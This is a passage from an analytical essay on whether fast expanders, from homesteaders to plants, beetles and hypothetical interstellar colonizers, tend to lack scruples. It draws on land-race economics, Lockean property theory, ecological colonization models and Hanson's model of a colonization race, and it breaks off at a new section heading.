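The reckless claimant fits premise 5 of the objection, that what makes an agent fast conflicts with having scruples. By ignoring harm to others, this claimant can profitably move seven years before the careful one. If it moves just before year 23, it makes a profit of about 6.3 in today's money, but only by imposing equal harm on others. Society gains nothing, so the saving Lueck expects from unequal claimants disappears when the advantage comes from harming others.

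The patient claimant, by contrast, gains an advantage from a trait that is not a vice. A small difference in patience helps more here than avoiding a fifth of the cost. Assadi's scrupulous group, which expands first and enjoys its gains later, would do well in this kind of race if it were truly willing to wait. Optimists do worst, because two of them racing each other would claim the asset at once, and the winner would pay 100 for something worth 50.

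### Homesteads and land runs

The best-studied real example is the settlement of the American West. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could claim free farmland by being first to register a plot at the local land office. They became full owners after living on the land and improving it for five years. *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024) reports that the policy transferred 270 million acres to private owners. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) criticized the policy for encouraging a wasteful rush.

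Haddock thought the government could avoid such waste by claiming the land itself and selling it when it became worth farming. Buyers would bid up to the value of the expected surplus, so they would have no reason to arrive early. Haddock also believed that the United States had given away little land by first possession, which is hard to accept given the 270 million acres. But selling was a real alternative, since cash buyers could usually purchase land for $1.25 an acre after the government surveyed and offered it. Homesteaders could claim the same land by occupying it, and they raced only one another for plots worth less than $1.25 an acre.

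Douglas Allen defended homesteading in 1991, arguing that an auction raises little money if the seller cannot protect the land, because buyers bid less for land they may lose. The federal government's hold on the West was weak, and rivals including the Confederacy, Britain and Native tribes claimed parts of it. Free land drew large numbers of settlers into chosen areas, and their presence made the government's claim effective. On this view, the policy was meant to bring settlers early, even if that wasted some farming income, because their presence secured the land. Allen and Leonard (2026), in *Why the Rush?*, extend the argument, presenting homesteading as a way to establish sovereignty without military force.

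This explains well why a government might choose a race, but it also shows how easily claiming can become displacement. Native tribes already lived in the West, and Haddock notes that they were earlier first possessors whose land counted as unowned only because the law did not recognize them. Military threats to federal control had largely passed by the late nineteenth century, yet most homesteading was still to come. Of the nearly 1.3 million homesteads that Allen and Leonard count in 16 western states, 63% date from after 1895.

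Allen and Leonard argue that the government was by then protecting itself against lawsuits. It had taken much tribal land by doubtful means, such as treaties signed under duress, and a court might one day have ordered its return. Once settlers had built farms and towns on the land, tribes that won in court could expect payment but not the land itself. Settlers who may never have attacked anyone thus completed the government's seizure. Uncertainty about ownership also lowered the land's price, so the land tended to attract homesteaders rather than cash buyers. Allen and Leonard find that late homesteading occurred mainly on taken land where the threat of legal challenge was greatest.

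The rule also affected what kind of settler came. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* (Mattheis and Raz 2019) compares land on either side of the boundary of a former Osage territory in southern Kansas. Inside the boundary, settlers had to pay, because the Osage had ceded the land on condition that the government sell it for their benefit. Outside it, settlers could homestead. The boundary followed arbitrary straight lines and plots were the same size on both sides, so the comparison is unusually clean. In 1990, housing values and rents were about half a standard deviation lower just outside the boundary than just inside. Mattheis and Raz found no such gap farther east, where the two sides differed little in homesteading because paying settlers had taken up the land outside the boundary before the Homestead Act passed.

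Mattheis and Raz suspect that the five-year farming requirement favored people with an advantage in agriculture. The requirement would have selected settlers for that advantage, not for their scruples. The two areas had similar mixes of industries by 1900, but from about 1910 the homesteading side was slower to move into manufacturing and other work. Because the study compares places with one another, it cannot show whether homesteading made the country as a whole poorer.

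The most literal races took place in Oklahoma, where entrants lined up and ran or rode for surveyed lots (Bohanon and Coelho 1998, *The Costs of Free Land*). Other land there went by lottery, which gave no advantage to speed. Allen and Leonard (2020), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, used the more than 73,000 homestead claims from the five rushes and one lottery to test Barzel's ideas.

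*How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings?* (2020) checked contemporary reports of huge crowds, many of whom went home with nothing, against land records and censuses, and found that the reports greatly overstate the numbers. Smaller crowds mean fewer wasted journeys, and perhaps many people with poor chances stayed away, as Lueck's argument would predict. But the rushes could still have been very wasteful, because in Barzel's model two evenly matched rivals are enough to use up the whole value of a plot.

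### Enough for latecomers

Even a race that wasted nothing would leave some people with no land. Philosophers have long asked whether the first claimant wrongs them. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people can acquire unowned land by mixing their labor with it, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition known as the Lockean proviso. Locke's theory was convenient for colonists. *Original Assignment of Private Property* explains that it implied they could freely homestead in America because the Indians still lived in a state of nature.

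A claimant can easily satisfy the proviso while land is plentiful, but once land is scarce, the proviso may forbid every claim. Robert Nozick set out the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who takes the last good plot breaks the proviso by leaving nothing for the next person. The previous claimant then broke it too, by leaving only a plot that nobody could rightfully take, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first.

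Nozick responded by weakening the condition, so that a claim is legitimate if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned and open to use. Taking the only water hole in a desert and charging whatever one likes would fail this test. Fencing the last empty field might pass it, because latecomers can gain more from buying the field's crops than they lose by being unable to walk across it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with no ownership. Latecomers might have done better if everyone had owned the land jointly, or if they had claimed it themselves.

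Whether a fast expander does anything wrong depends largely on which of these versions one accepts. Nozick's would allow one civilization to claim nearly every reachable galaxy, as long as slower civilizations were no worse off than if those galaxies had stayed empty, while Locke's would forbid this if the slower civilizations could have used some of them. Defenders of first claimants usually reply that latecomers share in the wealth the claimants create, but this argument is weaker in space because the inhabitants of distant galaxies could trade very little. Locke also required that nobody take more than they can use before it spoils. A settler who strips the timber from each plot just to reach the next would seem to violate this condition, however much land remained.

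Both of Locke's conditions would slow down anyone who followed them. In the earlier example of two settlers whose holdings double every 10 and 11 years, almost half of the million plots are still empty ten years before they run out, so neither settler has much warning that latecomers will go without. If the faster settler chooses to stop at half the territory, which it reaches after about 189 years, about 350,000 plots remain free. If the slower settler has no such scruple, it claims them all within another 19 years, and latecomers still get nothing.

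## What biology shows about fast breeding and fast spread

Most plants and animals settle empty ground without leaving anything for latecomers. Since the 1960s, biologists have studied which kinds do best while ground is empty, which do best once it is full, and how a population changes as it spreads. Their work is the closest we have to experimental evidence on premise 4 of the objection, that agents differ in how fast they claim resources. Some of it also bears on premise 5, that what makes an agent fast conflicts with scruple. Animals such as toads have no scruples, but we can ask whether the ones that lead an expansion are more aggressive or more wasteful than the ones behind them.

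### Empty islands and full ones

The simplest model of a population filling its space is the logistic equation:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*).

*N* is the number of individuals. *r* is the growth rate per individual, births minus deaths, when there is plenty of room. (It is not the interest rate from the land race.) *K* is the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the place can support. A small population grows almost exponentially, but its growth slows as it fills the space and stops at *K*.

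In *The Theory of Island Biogeography* (1967), Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson used the letters *r* and *K* to name two kinds of natural selection. The first arrivals on an island find abundant resources, so *r*-selection favors individuals that turn resources into offspring fastest. Once the island is full, *K*-selection favors individuals that can get by when resources are scarce and rivals are many.

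Suppose a quick breeder has an *r* of 1 and a *K* of 800, while a thrifty one has an *r* of 0.5 and a *K* of 1,000. If both respond to the total population, the quick breeder grows faster until there are about 667 individuals. After that, the thrifty one grows faster. Once the total passes 800, the quick breeder's numbers fall while the thrifty one's keep rising. Despite the quick breeder's early lead, the island eventually has 1,000 thrifty individuals and no quick ones.

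Eric Pianka greatly broadened this idea in 1970. His table, drawn up for an elementary biology class, linked *r*-selection to rapid development, early reproduction, small bodies, a single bout of breeding and short lives. *K*-selection was supposed to produce slow development, late and repeated reproduction, large bodies and long lives. MacArthur and Wilson had predicted far less. Their predictions about how organisms would evolve filled a single paragraph, according to *r- and K-Selection Revisited* (Reznick, Bryant and Bashey, 2002).

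By the early 1980s, according to Reznick and colleagues, a biologist who proposed to test the scheme would have seemed naive. Researchers had often classified a species as *r*-selected or *K*-selected from a few traits, then assumed its environment matched. For instance, a 1976 study of two lizard species classified the one that matured earlier and laid more clutches as *r*-selected, and predicted it had more food. The study hardly examined the food supply, and nobody knew how much either population fluctuated or what killed the lizards.

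In the models that replaced Pianka's scheme, the effect of extra deaths on breeding depends on the age of the animals that die. If more adults die, selection favors maturing early and putting more effort into breeding, since an animal that waits may die before it breeds. If more juveniles die, selection favors maturing later and putting less effort into breeding. If deaths rise equally at all ages and crowding has no effect, the best strategy does not change. A species can therefore evolve to breed fast in a place with no empty ground because predators keep killing its adults.

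Reznick's own work on guppies in Trinidad supports this approach but also shows that it left something out. Downstream, guppies live with pike cichlids, which eat adults. Above the waterfalls, they live only with a small killifish that eats juveniles. As the models predict, the downstream guppies mature earlier and put more into reproduction. But the researchers measured death rates in the wild and found that downstream guppies of all sizes died more often, which by itself should not have favored early breeding.

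In the simulations, 150 downstream guppies moved to an upstream site grew to more than 1,000 within a year in all nine runs, while upstream guppies at home averaged only 320 after three years. The fast breeders therefore seemed to do better in both places, which conflicts with the results of field experiments. When researchers moved real downstream guppies to upstream sites that had no guppies, their descendants evolved the slower way of life. Crowding, which the simulations ignored, probably explains the conflict. A later analysis that included crowding found that each type did equally well in its own environment.

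MacArthur and Wilson's core idea therefore still holds, in that the traits that win in empty places often differ from those that win in full ones. Laurence Mueller and colleagues tested this by rearing fruit flies at persistently low or high densities. The low-density flies evolved faster population growth when uncrowded and slower growth when crowded. The high-density flies evolved larvae that competed better for food, but neither group evolved the full set of traits in Pianka's table. Pitcher-plant mosquitoes from crowded and uncrowded populations likewise differed in competitive ability but not in the timing of their life cycles.

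The crowded fly larvae competed partly by eating faster. Crowding does not reliably lead to efficient use of food, let alone restraint, so we should not assume that a universe with no unclaimed resources would favor gentler agents than one still being settled.

*Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* argues for returning to the original meaning of the terms, in which an *r*-selected population is almost always growing exponentially. No population can do this for long, so its growth must alternate with crashes. A settlement phase is different because it is one long period of growth that may never recur. Whether thrifty breeders then replace quick ones depends on how land passes to new owners. On the imaginary island, the quick breeders disappeared because they kept dying and the thrifty took their places, so they would have remained if nobody had died.

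### Patches with and without displacement

Ecologists have a simple way to study who ends up with which sites. Imagine a field divided into a very large number of sites, each with room for one plant. One species, the *fighter*, can displace the other from a site. The other, the *colonizer*, can never displace the fighter but spreads to new sites faster. Let *F* and *C* be the fractions of sites they hold, *f* and *c* their colonization rates, and *m* the death rate for both. In a model that David Tilman published in 1994, the fractions change as follows:

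d*F*/d*t* = *fF*(1 − *F*) − *mF*

d*C*/d*t* = *cC*(1 − *F* − *C*) − *mC* − *fFC*

*Competition and Species Packing in Patchy Environments* (Buttel, Durrett and Levin, 2002) describes a model in which fighters can take any site not held by another fighter and lose sites only through death. Colonizers can take only empty sites, and they lose sites both through death and to arriving fighters.

If the death rate is 0.1, the fighter's colonization rate 0.2 and the colonizer's 0.5, the fighter settles at 1 − 0.1/0.2, or 50% of sites. The colonizer's gains and losses balance when 0.5 × (0.5 − *C*) = 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, where *C* is its share of sites, so it holds 10%. The other 40% are empty. The colonizer survives by reaching empty sites before the fighter does, but it would die out if its colonization rate were below 0.4, twice the fighter's.

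Now forbid displacement, so that both species can take only empty sites:

d*F*/d*t* = *fF*(1 − *F* − *C*) − *mF*

d*C*/d*t* = *cC*(1 − *F* − *C*) − *mC*

The fighter can now replace its dead only if at least half of all sites are empty, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The colonizer needs just a fifth to be empty, so it keeps spreading until too few empty sites remain for the fighter. The fighter dies out, and the colonizer ends up with 80% of sites.

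Setting deaths to zero changes both results. If the fighter can displace the colonizer, it eventually takes every site. If it cannot, both species claim sites until none are left, after which their shares stay fixed. Those shares depend on how many sites each species held at the start. The table assumes each started with 1% of sites.

| | Fighter | Colonizer | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement, with deaths | 50% | 10% | 40% |
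| Displacement, no deaths | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| No displacement, with deaths | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| No displacement, no deaths | 6% | 94% | 0% |

The final row repeats the earlier example of the two settlers, with a wider gap in speed. If each species had started with 10% of sites, the fighter would have finished with 23%.

If holders die but are never displaced, the colonizer keeps its advantage because it is more likely to claim each vacated site. How fast it takes over depends on how often sites fall vacant. Suppose the two species have filled the field equally and deaths then begin at a very low rate. The colonizer's share rises from 50% to about 69% after one average lifetime, and to about 97% after five. Five lifetimes is 50 years for plants that live ten years, but would be 50 million years for holders that lasted ten million years on average. Secure possession therefore continues to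 favor colonizers only while sites keep falling vacant. Otherwise, it preserves the division that initial colonization produced.

Defense can also be partial. Suppose a fighter's seed that lands on a colonizer's site takes over the site only some of the time. With the rates above, the fighter can enter a field full of colonizers only if more than 37.5% of these attempts succeed, so the colonizers' defense can be far from perfect and still keep the fighter out.

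The difference between the two models mattered to ecologists because Tilman's had seemed to explain how so many species can live together. In *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off*, Miller, Clenet and colleagues (2024) gave species random colonization rates, ranked the slower ones as better fighters, and found that about half of any large pool survived. But in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, Yu and Wilson (2001) showed that this trade-off alone cannot preserve both good colonizers and good competitors if seedlings cannot displace adults and better competitors have no advantage in claiming the sites that dead adults leave. *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities* (2026) makes the same point about many species. If none can displace a holder, only one survives unless their rates balance exactly. In these models,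 takeovers preserve variety, and banning them lets the fastest claimant eliminate everyone else without a fight.

Displacement seems to occur among some sea squirts and among grassland plants, where a seedling that needs less from the soil can starve an established neighbor. It is negligible in tropical forests, because a tree shades any seedling beneath it. Yet these forests contain a great many tree species, so something missing from the simple model must protect the slower ones.

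The fighter may do better in the contest for vacant sites. Kisdi and Geritz (2003), in *Competition–colonization trade-off between perennial plants*, assumed that no seedling could displace an adult, but that a single fighter seedling would win a vacant site against any number of colonizer seedlings. Both species could then persist under a fair range of conditions. If the colonizer's adults lived much longer than the fighter's, however, whichever species became common first could sometimes keep the other out.

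This is relevant to the short early wars that Millidge expects when two colonizers reach a galaxy at the same time. A slow expander that wins these wars might still get a substantial share, even if it can never dislodge a settled rival.

Sites may also differ. Yu and Wilson found that both species can survive if sites are close together in some areas and far apart in others, because one species can then specialize in producing many seeds and the other in sending them far. A slow claimant may likewise persist if some of the territory suits it better. Slow claimants do worst in the model with identical sites, where they have nowhere to specialize.

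### The speed of a wave

In the patch models, every empty site is equally easy to reach. In most real expansions, only the outermost individuals have empty ground beside them, and the population advances as a wave. Biologists have calculated the speed of such waves since Ronald Fisher's work in 1937.

Near the front there are so few individuals that crowding hardly matters. If *n* is the density of the population at position *x*, then

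∂*n*/∂*t* = *rn* + *D* ∂²*n*/∂*x*².

The first term is growth. The second is movement, where the diffusion coefficient *D* measures how far individuals wander: after time *t*, a typical one is about √(2*Dt*) from where it started. Suppose the density falls off exponentially ahead of the front, as *e*^(−*a*(*x* − *vt*)), where *v* is the wave's speed. Substituting this into the equation gives *v* = *r*/*a* + *Da*. The lowest possible speed is

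*v* = 2√(*rD*),

and a population that starts in a limited area settles down to it. With an *r* of 0.5 a year and a *D* of 2 square kilometers a year, the front moves 2 kilometers a year.

Breeding and wandering count equally in this formula. Because of the square root, doubling either one raises the speed by only 41%. *K* does not appear in the formula, so a population that uses its land well advances no faster than one that uses it badly, provided both grow and move equally fast at the front.

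The formula describes a whole population, but within it a small difference in speed can have a much larger effect, because faster individuals reach the empty land while slower ones end up surrounded by neighbors. If two types of plant are equally fertile, but one type's seeds travel at most 1 meter and the other's at most 2 meters, then after ten generations only the second type can be found between 10 and 20 meters from the start. This is *spatial sorting*, which *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* describes as a spatial version of natural selection. It requires no difference in survival or fertility. In species that mate, it also brings fast individuals together at the front, so their offspring are likely to inherit speed from both parents. Those offspring have a further advantage because they have plenty of food and few competitors.

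Cane toads in Australia are the best-known example. Sugar researchers brought them to Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles that were damaging the cane. The toads' rate of spread later rose sixfold, and those near the front evolved longer legs and became more likely to keep moving. If the wave formula applied to them, that increase would require a 36-fold increase in *rD*. But the formula assumes aimless wandering, and a toad that travels in a straight line covers far more ground.

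This kind of field evidence is limited because Australia has had only one toad invasion. Toads might also have sped up because they reached better habitat, or because people accidentally transported a few. *The accelerating anuran* notes that animals at expanding edges often disperse faster than those in the core, but the difference has proved heritable in only some cases. To find out how much evolution contributes, researchers needed to repeat the same expansion many times, with and without evolution.

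### Expansions in pots and Petri dishes

Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, tested how evolution affects the spread of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed often used in laboratory studies. They sowed equal numbers of 14 genetic lines in a pot at one end of a row and used simulated rain to help scatter the seeds. In half of the experiment, the plants evolved freely for six generations. In the other half, the researchers replaced each new generation of seedlings with the same number of plants grown from the original seed mix, so no line could become more common over the generations by spreading better.

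Evolving populations spread 11% farther than non-evolving ones when the pots stood side by side, a difference that could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.06). With gaps between pots 12 times the average distance a seed traveled, they spread three times as far as the non-evolving ones. The plants that led these expansions tended to come from taller lines whose seeds traveled farther. They were also better competitors, probably because a population facing a wide gap becomes crowded before any seed crosses it, so the lines that cope with crowding send out the most seeds.

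Stars are like habitat patches separated by extremely wide gaps. If these results apply to space at all, they suggest that small differences in the ability to cross gaps could matter a great deal, and that success may depend on more than speed.

Two teams ran similar experiments with beetles, which mix their genes by mating. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, released 50 bean beetles at one end of a row of Petri dishes, each containing seven black-eyed peas. The beetles had two hours per generation to crawl through tubes to neighboring dishes. In nine of the eighteen rows, the researchers then put all the beetles back at random, leaving the number of males and the number of females in each dish unchanged. This removed any link between a beetle's ancestry and its position without changing how crowded each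 dish was.

After ten generations, the unshuffled beetles had spread 8.9% farther on average than the shuffled ones. Their descendants also traveled farther when the researchers tested them under identical conditions, but they did not breed faster. The largest effect was on chance variation in speed, which was 41 times as great among the unshuffled rows as among the shuffled ones. Most unshuffled rows were faster, but the two slowest rows were also unshuffled.

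Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, used 60 rows of flour beetles and the same kind of shuffling. After eight generations, evolution had raised the average speed by 6%, and the variance in distance had almost doubled. When uncrowded, descendants of the front beetles dispersed 35% more than descendants of shuffled beetles, though the margin of error just included zero. They dispersed 92% more than beetles from where the expansion began. But their population growth rate was 9.9% lower than that of the shuffled beetles. Using the wave formula, Weiss-Lehman and colleagues estimated that the two changes together could raise the speed by at most 13%.

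Surprisingly, beetles evolved to breed more slowly in a place full of empty sites, where *r*-selection should have been strong. The researchers suspect *gene surfing*. A few individuals start each new settlement at the front, so any harmful mutation they happen to carry can become common in all the settlements that follow. In *Evolution is more repeatable in the introduction than range expansion phase* (2023), Tittes, Weiss-Lehman and colleagues compared the DNA of beetles from the same experiment. The genetic changes at the front differed more from row to row than the changes that came with settling into the laboratory, and the front populations were worse at getting rid of harmful variants.

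The three experiments support a modest version of the claim that a frontier selects for speed. Evolution sped up the spread in all three on average, but only by about a tenth or less where suitable sites adjoined one another. All three ran for ten generations or fewer and drew on differences already present at the start. The toads in Australia had decades for new differences to arise, so a larger effect there is plausible. Breeding rate did not rise in either beetle experiment. The front of an expansion selects for traits that help individuals reach the next site, and those traits don't necessarily help them use the site well or even leave many offspring.

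An expander can trade away only so much reproduction for the ability to travel. *Anomalous invasion dynamics due to dispersal polymorphism and dispersal–reproduction trade-offs* describes a hypothetical strain that travels very well but is infertile. Such a strain would not advance the invasion at all, because it would have no offspring to make the next journey.

### Aggressive bluebirds and cooperative yeast

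These experiments measured speed, not how the animals treated one another. Two other studies examined treatment of others, and their results suggest opposite conclusions.

Western bluebirds spread across the northwestern United States in the late twentieth century, into land where the closely related mountain bluebird already lived. In *Coupling of dispersal and aggression facilitates the rapid range expansion of a passerine bird* (2007), Renée Duckworth and Alexander Badyaev found that the most aggressive western males were the most likely to move to the front of the expansion, where they displaced the less aggressive mountain bluebirds. Once the mountain bluebirds had gone, the western population became much less aggressive over the following generations. Aggression was highly heritable, and it declined through natural selection, not because individual birds became less aggressive.

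This case supports premise 5 less strongly than it first appears to. The pioneers were aggressive, but they were taking land that mountain bluebirds already held, and their aggression helped because the defense was weak. If the residents had been impossible to dislodge, the aggressive males would have gained little from attacking them. The link between traits should still worry someone who relies on secure defense. In these birds, the males readier to move were also readier to fight, so empty land would have attracted aggressive pioneers even with nobody there to attack. The later decline in aggression is more encouraging, though it took place in a population whose members kept dying and being born.

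By contrast, Manoshi Datta and colleagues found that spreading into new territory favored cooperation in yeast (*Range expansion promotes cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation*, 2013). Some yeast cells, the *cooperators*, make an enzyme that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars outside the cell. Most of these sugars drift away to other cells, including *defectors*, which spend no energy making the enzyme. In a well-mixed, crowded culture, defectors do well by living off their neighbors. But a front made up mostly of defectors has little food and advances slowly. When the researchers let mixed populations spread through a row of wells, cooperators became more common at the front. They could also outrun a wave of defectors behind them.

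Among these yeast, the fastest expanders were the ones that did most for their neighbors. The result depends on pioneer groups having to produce something together before they can grow, since freeloaders hold such groups back. A settlement around a distant star might be like this, because its members would have to build an entire industry without outside help. But the yeast cooperated only with others at the same site. A group whose members treat one another well may still take everything in its path, and premise 5 concerns how expanders treat outsiders as well as each other.

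Selection at a frontier may sometimes lead to restrained use of resources. Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, let populations spread through small laboratory landscapes and found that those at the margins evolved to disperse more, as expected. They also found higher population densities at the margins than in the core, the reverse of what earlier theory predicted. They attribute this to a trade-off between dispersal and foraging, which made the pioneers more "prudent" feeders that exploited their food less heavily. If they are right, this restraint was a side effect of selection for dispersal.

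So biology gives no general reason to expect premise 5 to hold. In each case, whether the front-runners were aggressive, generous or frugal depended on which other traits went with moving fast in that species. For settlers, we would also have to ask which traits go with moving fast in their particular circumstances, and the answer might differ between frontiers.

### Settlers that plan and copy themselves

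The wave formula requires only growth and movement, so a version of it could apply to machines as well as toads. Spatial sorting also requires that settlements differ in speed and pass those differences on to the new settlements they establish. Hanson's model of interstellar colonization relies on spatial sorting. But several things that shaped the experiments would be absent, or much weaker, among agents that think ahead and make exact copies of themselves.

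Exact copying prevents gene surfing because it creates no new mutations for the front to carry along. An expander that copied itself exactly would avoid the decline in growth that slowed the flour beetles, so it could keep up its speed over far more generations. But its copies would be identical, so sorting could not make the lineage faster or shift its values toward growth for its own sake. Selection could act only between lineages that differed at the start, or between colonies that chose to redesign themselves.

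The *Arabidopsis* experiment comes closest to this case. The plants almost always fertilize themselves, so each of the 14 lines bred nearly true. Evolution made their expansions more predictable, unlike those of the beetles. Ochocki and Miller suggest that without genetic mixing, the fastest line takes over the front each time. A race among exact copiers might therefore depend less on luck than a race among animals, leaving slow lineages less chance of winning. Luck would still play some part. In the unbroken rows, some lines seem to have stayed ahead because their first few seeds happened to land farther out.

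Planning matters even more, because an agent that plans can spread as fast as possible while land is empty and change its habits when the land runs out. A toad born with long legs keeps them when there is nowhere left to go, and guppies or bluebirds can adapt to a full habitat only over generations, as some individuals leave more descendants than others. The biological contrast between types that win on empty ground and types that win on full ground therefore applies much less to agents that plan, since a single agent can behave as both. Assadi's scrupulous group would do this by racing first and planting gardens later. A ruthless group could do it too, so it might not lose its holdings to thriftier rivals as the quick breeders on the imaginary island did.

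Planners may also differ less in speed than animals do. Toads evolved to go faster because they had a lot of room to improve. Civilizations with the best possible spacecraft would all be close to the same physical limit, so sorting would have less variation in speed to act on. They might still differ in how long they stopped at each star before sending out the next craft.

The difference that matters most for the patch models is that every plant eventually dies and leaves a site for another to claim, while a civilization that maintains itself and never abandons a star leaves no such openings. Even a civilization that expands very slowly could keep its few stars for as long as they last.

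## Hanson's model of a colonization race

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson models settlers who, unlike beetles in a row of Petri dishes, can choose to wait another year before moving on or to build sturdier bodies for a longer trip. He asks which choices a long race between the stars would favor. The paper remained a draft. In a 1999 mailing-list post, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson reported that the journal *Icarus* had asked for a revised version. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, his 2008 essay explaining the same model without equations, still cited it as a working paper.

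### Seeds and empty sites

A seed lands at an empty site, such as a star, and builds a colony from whatever it finds there. The colony then launches its own seeds, which fly well past the nearest stars before landing. Many are lost on the way. Seeds may be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, or at least can change over the generations, and that each colony is free to act on its own values. In his model, nobody can enforce rights to an empty site, because seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light are hard to police, so each site goes to whoever lands first. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is much the same for everyone.

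In the 2008 essay, Hanson also assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, although an attacker might have enough resources for weapons that destroy a site from a distance. Under this defense dominance, which was supposed to favor peaceful agents, settlers have almost no reason to conquer one another but still compete intensely.

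### The leading-edge condition

Hanson measures a colony's success by its *generational growth*,

*G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*).

*R* is the resources the colony has left at launch after building its launch equipment. *C* is the resources needed for one seed, so *R*/*C* is the number of seeds. *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive, which rises with distance. *G* is the average number of new colonies that each colony founds at the front, where nearly every site ahead is empty.

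If *x* is the distance from one colony to the next generation and *T* is the time between their landings, a lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. Hanson's leading-edge condition is that the lineages at the front maximize *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

To see why, suppose that seeds fly at 90% of the speed of light and that 1% of the surviving seeds fail in each light-year. After 100 years a colony can launch 22,000 seeds. If it aims for sites 900 light-years away, it needs about 8,100 seeds for each arrival, so 2.7 seeds arrive on average. The lineage almost triples each generation and covers 900 light-years every 1,100 years.

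Suppose another lineage aims for sites 990 light-years away. On average, only 1.1 of each colony's seeds arrive, so the lineage multiplies much more slowly, but it covers 990 light-years every 1,200 years. After 10,000 light-years it is about 100 years ahead. Its numbers are still growing, so in time it will occupy many of the sites that the first lineage was heading for. A third lineage could beat it by aiming a little farther or leaving a little sooner. As long as *G* is above 1, a lineage can trade some growth in numbers for more speed. This stops only when each colony founds one new colony on average, which in this example means a hop of 1,000 light-years.

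So on average, only one of the seeds a front-running colony launches succeeds. Hanson compares this to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows up to scatter its own. As in the farmers' land race, competition uses up the surplus, because a colony with resources to spare could have used them to go faster.

The best launch date depends on how the colony grows. The table shows one possible case, with the same seed speed and loss rate as before.

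| Years before launch | Seeds | Hop with one expected survivor | Average speed of the lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 300 light-years | 78.3% of light speed |
| 100 | 22,000 | 1,000 light-years | 82.6% |
| 200 | 440,000 | 1,300 light-years | 79.1% |

The colony that leaves after 50 years has so few seeds that it can make only a short hop. The one that waits 200 years has 20 times as many seeds as the one that waits 100, but it can hop only 300 light-years farther.

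### How fast the front moves

At the best launch date, the speed of the front *w* satisfies

1/*w* = 1/*v* + *m*/*g*,

where *v* is the speed of the seeds, *m* is the loss rate per light-year at the end of the flight, and *g* is the colony's growth rate when it launches.

We can derive this by considering the effect of waiting one more year. If *m* is 0.01 and *g* is 0.1 per year, the colony gains about 10% more seeds, enough to lengthen its hop by 10 light-years and still expect one survivor. Covering those 10 light-years takes the year of waiting plus 11.1 years of flight, a speed of 10/12.1, or 0.826 times the speed of light. If this were faster than the lineage's average speed, waiting would raise the average, and if it were slower, the colony should have left already. The two speeds are therefore equal at the best launch date.

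The term *m*/*g* is the waiting time per light-year of progress, here a tenth of a year. Halving the growth rate to 0.05 doubles the waiting time and slows the front to 0.763*c*. Over 10,000 light-years, the slower settlers arrive about 1,000 years after the faster ones. Doubling the loss rate would have the same effect.

Faster seeds may not speed up the front if they are also lost more often. Raising their speed from 0.9*c* to 0.99*c* would increase the front's speed from 0.826*c* to 0.901*c* if losses stayed the same. But if the faster flight doubled the loss rate, the front would still move at 0.826*c*.

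A later settlement model, in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), calculates the front's speed in much the same way, dividing the length of a hop by the flight time plus the time needed to launch the next craft. With a 1,000-light-year hop and a 100-year wait, it also gives 0.826*c*. If craft head for random stars within that range, the average hop is only 750 light-years and the front slows to about 0.80*c*. The model takes the waiting time as an input, whereas Hanson works out which waiting time would win.

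### Patience at the front

Several of Hanson's results imply that this kind of race rewards waiting. If the loss rate is constant, settlers at the front never launch while their colony's growth is still speeding up. Hanson suggests that the same may apply to the first launches from our solar system. Economic growth on Earth has tended to accelerate over history, so settlers who wanted their descendants to stay competitive would not leave in earnest until that trend reversed.

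*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) gives an example of a patient group overtaking a stronger one. The stronger group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a destination 200 light-years away at 0.83*c*, which takes 240 years. The weaker group can reach only 0.55*c*, so a direct trip would take about 360 years. But if it first collects resources from nearby systems and uses them all for one fast trip, it arrives after 214 years in total. The stronger group loses only because it made the mistake of not collecting nearby resources too.

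Hanson's settlers also have good reason to build carefully, because a settler who launched flimsy seeds to save time would soon drop out of the race. If each seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of arriving, halving the loss rate raises the chance to its square root, one in a million. A trillion plain seeds are therefore worth as much as a million seeds that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far. In the earlier example, halving the loss rate would cut the number of seeds needed for a 1,000-light-year hop from 22,000 to about 150. A colony would gain from the sturdier design even if each seed took 100 times as many resources to build.

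Most surprisingly, settlers have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep pace with the front. They care about where their descendants are relative to the front, not the date. With the numbers above, a colony at the front loses about 10% of its value for each year it is late to a given place, but a colony founded a million years later is worth just as much if it is 826,000 light-years farther out.

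This weakens the support that recklessness seemed to give premise 5. In Hanson's model, a colony that spends decades testing its seeds may beat one that does not, if the tests reduce losses enough. The model does favor carelessness about old sites, because settlers at the front have no reason to care what happens to a site after their seeds have left. The 2008 essay describes them as neglecting such sites.

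### Who is left behind the front

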